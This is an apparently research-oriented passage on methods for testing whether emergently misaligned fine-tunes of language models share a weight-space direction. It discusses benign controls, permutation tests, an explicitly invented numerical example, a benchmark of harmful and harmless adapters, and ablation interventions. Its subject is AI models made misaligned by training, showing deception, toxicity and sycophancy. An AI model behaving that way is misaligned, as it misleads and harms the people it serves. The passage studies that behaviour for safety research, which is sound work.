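T can be positive even if no direction is specific to misalignment, because harmful data might push a model further along a direction common to all fine-tuning. T can also miss a real shared direction. If every harmful update contains a vector v and every harmless one contains −v, misaligned pairs and benign pairs are equally similar, so T is zero.

The misaligned–benign pairs help with both problems. If harmful updates merely contain more of a direction that harmless updates also contain, the misaligned–benign cosine will be about the geometric mean of the misaligned–misaligned and benign–benign cosines. If harmful and harmless updates contain opposite vectors, it will be lower than both.

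Another approach is to subtract a harmless update from each harmful one and compare the results. This removes whatever the two kinds of training share equally, but only if each harmful update has its own control. Suppose h₁, h₂ and b are unrelated updates of equal length L, so their inner products are zero. Subtracting b from both harmful updates gives

⟨h₁ − b, h₂ − b⟩ = ⟨h₁, h₂⟩ − ⟨h₁, b⟩ − ⟨b, h₂⟩ + ‖b‖² = L²

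The difference vectors each have a squared length of 2L², so their cosine is L²/(2L²) = 0.5. The two unrelated updates look strongly related because both differences contain −b.

The same problem occurs in medical trials that compare several treatments with one placebo group. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* gives the correlation between two such comparisons as 1/(1 + k), where the placebo group has k times as many patients as each treatment group. The same formula applies to updates if the researcher subtracts the average of k unrelated harmless runs from each one. Averaging four runs instead of using one lowers the false cosine from 0.5 to 0.2.

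Separate controls do remove it. For unrelated updates,

⟨h₁ − b₁, h₂ − b₂⟩ = ⟨h₁, h₂⟩ − ⟨h₁, b₂⟩ − ⟨b₁, h₂⟩ + ⟨b₁, b₂⟩ = 0

If all four updates also contain the same vector g, it contributes ‖g‖² − ‖g‖² − ‖g‖² + ‖g‖² = 0. Subtracting Haseeb and Tahir's single benign organism from each of their three misaligned organisms would create the error.

A permutation test for the difference vectors needs one more domain. Swapping the labels in a domain reverses its difference vector, and reversing all the vectors leaves every cosine unchanged. Each combination of swaps therefore ties with at least one other, so the smallest possible p-value with n domains is 2/2ⁿ. With five domains that is 0.063, which misses the 0.05 threshold, and with six it is 0.031.

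### Two invented claims

The numbers in this example are invented. Two studies each train misaligned and benign models in five domains. They compare updates to 5,120 × 5,120 matrices. The main measure is the signed cosine, and the overlap is computed with k = 16 output directions.

| Invented averages | Claim A, overlap | Claim A, cosine | Claim B, overlap | Claim B, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
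| Isotropic value | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Structured null | 0.09 | 0.000 | 0.09 | 0.000 |
| Benign pairs | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| Misaligned–benign pairs | 0.20 | 0.031 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| Misaligned pairs | 0.21 | 0.032 | 0.27 | 0.080 |
| Seed-to-seed pairs | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.40 | 0.150 |

Claim A far exceeds the isotropic null. Its overlap of 0.21 is 67 times the chance value, and its cosine of 0.032 is about 160 standard deviations from zero. It also exceeds the structured null, but the benign pairs are almost as similar, so T is only 0.032 − 0.030 = 0.002. Suppose the five domains contribute 0.009, 0.007, 0.002, −0.003 and −0.005. Of the 32 combinations of swaps, eight give a T of at least 0.002, so p = 8/32 = 0.25 and Claim A fails the benign control.

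For Claim B, T is 0.080 − 0.030 = 0.050. If the contributions are 0.071, 0.062, 0.049, 0.040 and 0.028, all are positive, so no other combination gives as large a T, and p = 1/32 = 0.031. The result also can't be explained by misaligned updates containing more of a direction they share with the benign updates, because the misaligned–benign cosine would then be about √(0.080 × 0.030) = 0.049 instead of 0.030. Claim B therefore passes both tests. The simplest reading is that about 5% of each misaligned update's squared length lies along a direction that the benign updates lack.

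A shared control would have hidden the difference between the claims. If the researchers had subtracted the same benign update from every misaligned update, the difference vectors would have had a cosine of about 0.50 for Claim A and 0.53 for Claim B. With separate controls, the cosines are 0.00 for Claim A and about 0.03 for Claim B.

### Models and data that already exist

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the November 2026 benchmark with 104 control adapters, covers much of this design. It includes eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on 13 harmful datasets and their harmless counterparts. All the adapters have rank 32 and were trained without weight decay. In 12 of the 13 pairs, the harmful and harmless answers are to the same prompts. With 12 matched domains, a test on a single base model could give a p-value as small as 1/4,096, or about 0.0002.

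The exception is insecure code, which shares less than 5% of prompts with its secure-code control. This pair also includes the one anomalous control, the Ministral trained on secure code. The paper suggests that fine-tuning on any code may have caused part of that model's shift. A test should leave this pair out or replace the control with secure answers to the insecure-code prompts.

The 12 remaining datasets may not cover 12 independent domains. Their names fall into two families with common suffixes, which suggests that many of them come from the same sources. If one source generated its harmful answers in one style, models trained on those answers could be similar because of that style. Comparing only pairs from different families would reduce this risk. Three datasets also target a behaviour, such as sycophancy, across many subjects.

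The benchmark has one run per dataset, so it can't show how similar two runs on the same dataset would be with different seeds. Which runs share an initialization is also unclear. According to the main text, each control used the same seed as its harmful counterpart, but according to an appendix, their adapter seeds differ. If all the harmful runs share one initial A matrix and all the controls share another, a harmful run and a control will look less similar than two harmful runs or two controls. The difference vectors would then have a positive cosine even if the harmful runs had nothing specific in common. Comparing the A matrices would show which runs share an initialization.

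Some base models suit the test better than others. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 barely became misaligned, with an average shift of 0.001 on a scale where 1 is the worst. Ministral shifted most, by 0.565, but also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so damage to the model may explain some of its similarity across domains. Llama-3.3-70B shifted by 0.306 and lost only 1.7 points.

Models with similar misalignment rates can also behave differently. The benchmark scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, toxicity and discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight questions Betley and colleagues selected, the median difference was 0.28 on the behaviour where each pair differed most. If a test finds no shared direction, the reason may be that the models are misaligned in different ways.

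A researcher who prefers to train new models can use the benchmark's collection, which contains 41 datasets that earlier work reported to cause emergent misalignment. Thirty of these datasets have matched harmless answers.

### Testing behaviour directly

Similar updates need not produce similar behaviour. For each of 30 new articles, Pulici and colleagues searched a bank of 120 adapters for the one closest in weight space to the article's own adapter. The chosen adapter came from the right subject area 26 times, but it recalled only 0.435 of the article's facts, compared with 0.415 for a random adapter. With only 30 articles, the test could have missed an advantage over the random adapter up to about four fifths as large as the own adapter's. Soligo and colleagues found with their rank-1 adapter that dissimilar updates can also have similar effects.

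An intervention tests the claim more directly. If misaligned models share a mechanism, disabling what one model uses should make another less misaligned. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing weights identified from one harmful domain often reduced the emergent misalignment caused by another, while removing random weights did not. Removing weights linked to harmful responses in general, a stricter control, didn't reduce it either. Removing weights identified in the same way from harmless fine-tunes would be an even stricter control.

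The matched design makes such a control easy to build. The researcher takes a direction from the misaligned model in one domain, removes it from the misaligned model in another, and measures the fall in misaligned answers. As a control, the researcher repeats this with a direction from the benign model in the first domain, scaled to remove an equal share of the activations' squared length. If the first direction is specific to misalignment, removing it should reduce misaligned answers more than removing the benign one in every domain. The researcher should also check that the answers remain coherent and that the model keeps its other abilities. The number of domains still limits how small the p-value can be, however many answers a judge scores.

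A failed intervention doesn't show that a direction was irrelevant, because several mechanisms may each be enough to produce the behaviour, and when one is removed, another may take over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* emphasises this possibility, called overdetermination. A successful intervention also doesn't show that the direction is the only route to the behaviour. Nadaf edited a model's weights to clear the persona subspace, but about 97% of the subspace's activity re-formed, and misalignment reappeared at the same dose as in the unedited model.

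An intervention also supports claims only about the space where it is made, as the contrast between Nadaf's activation and gradient experiments shows. A claim that models share a direction in weight space therefore requires removing or transplanting part of the weight update itself.
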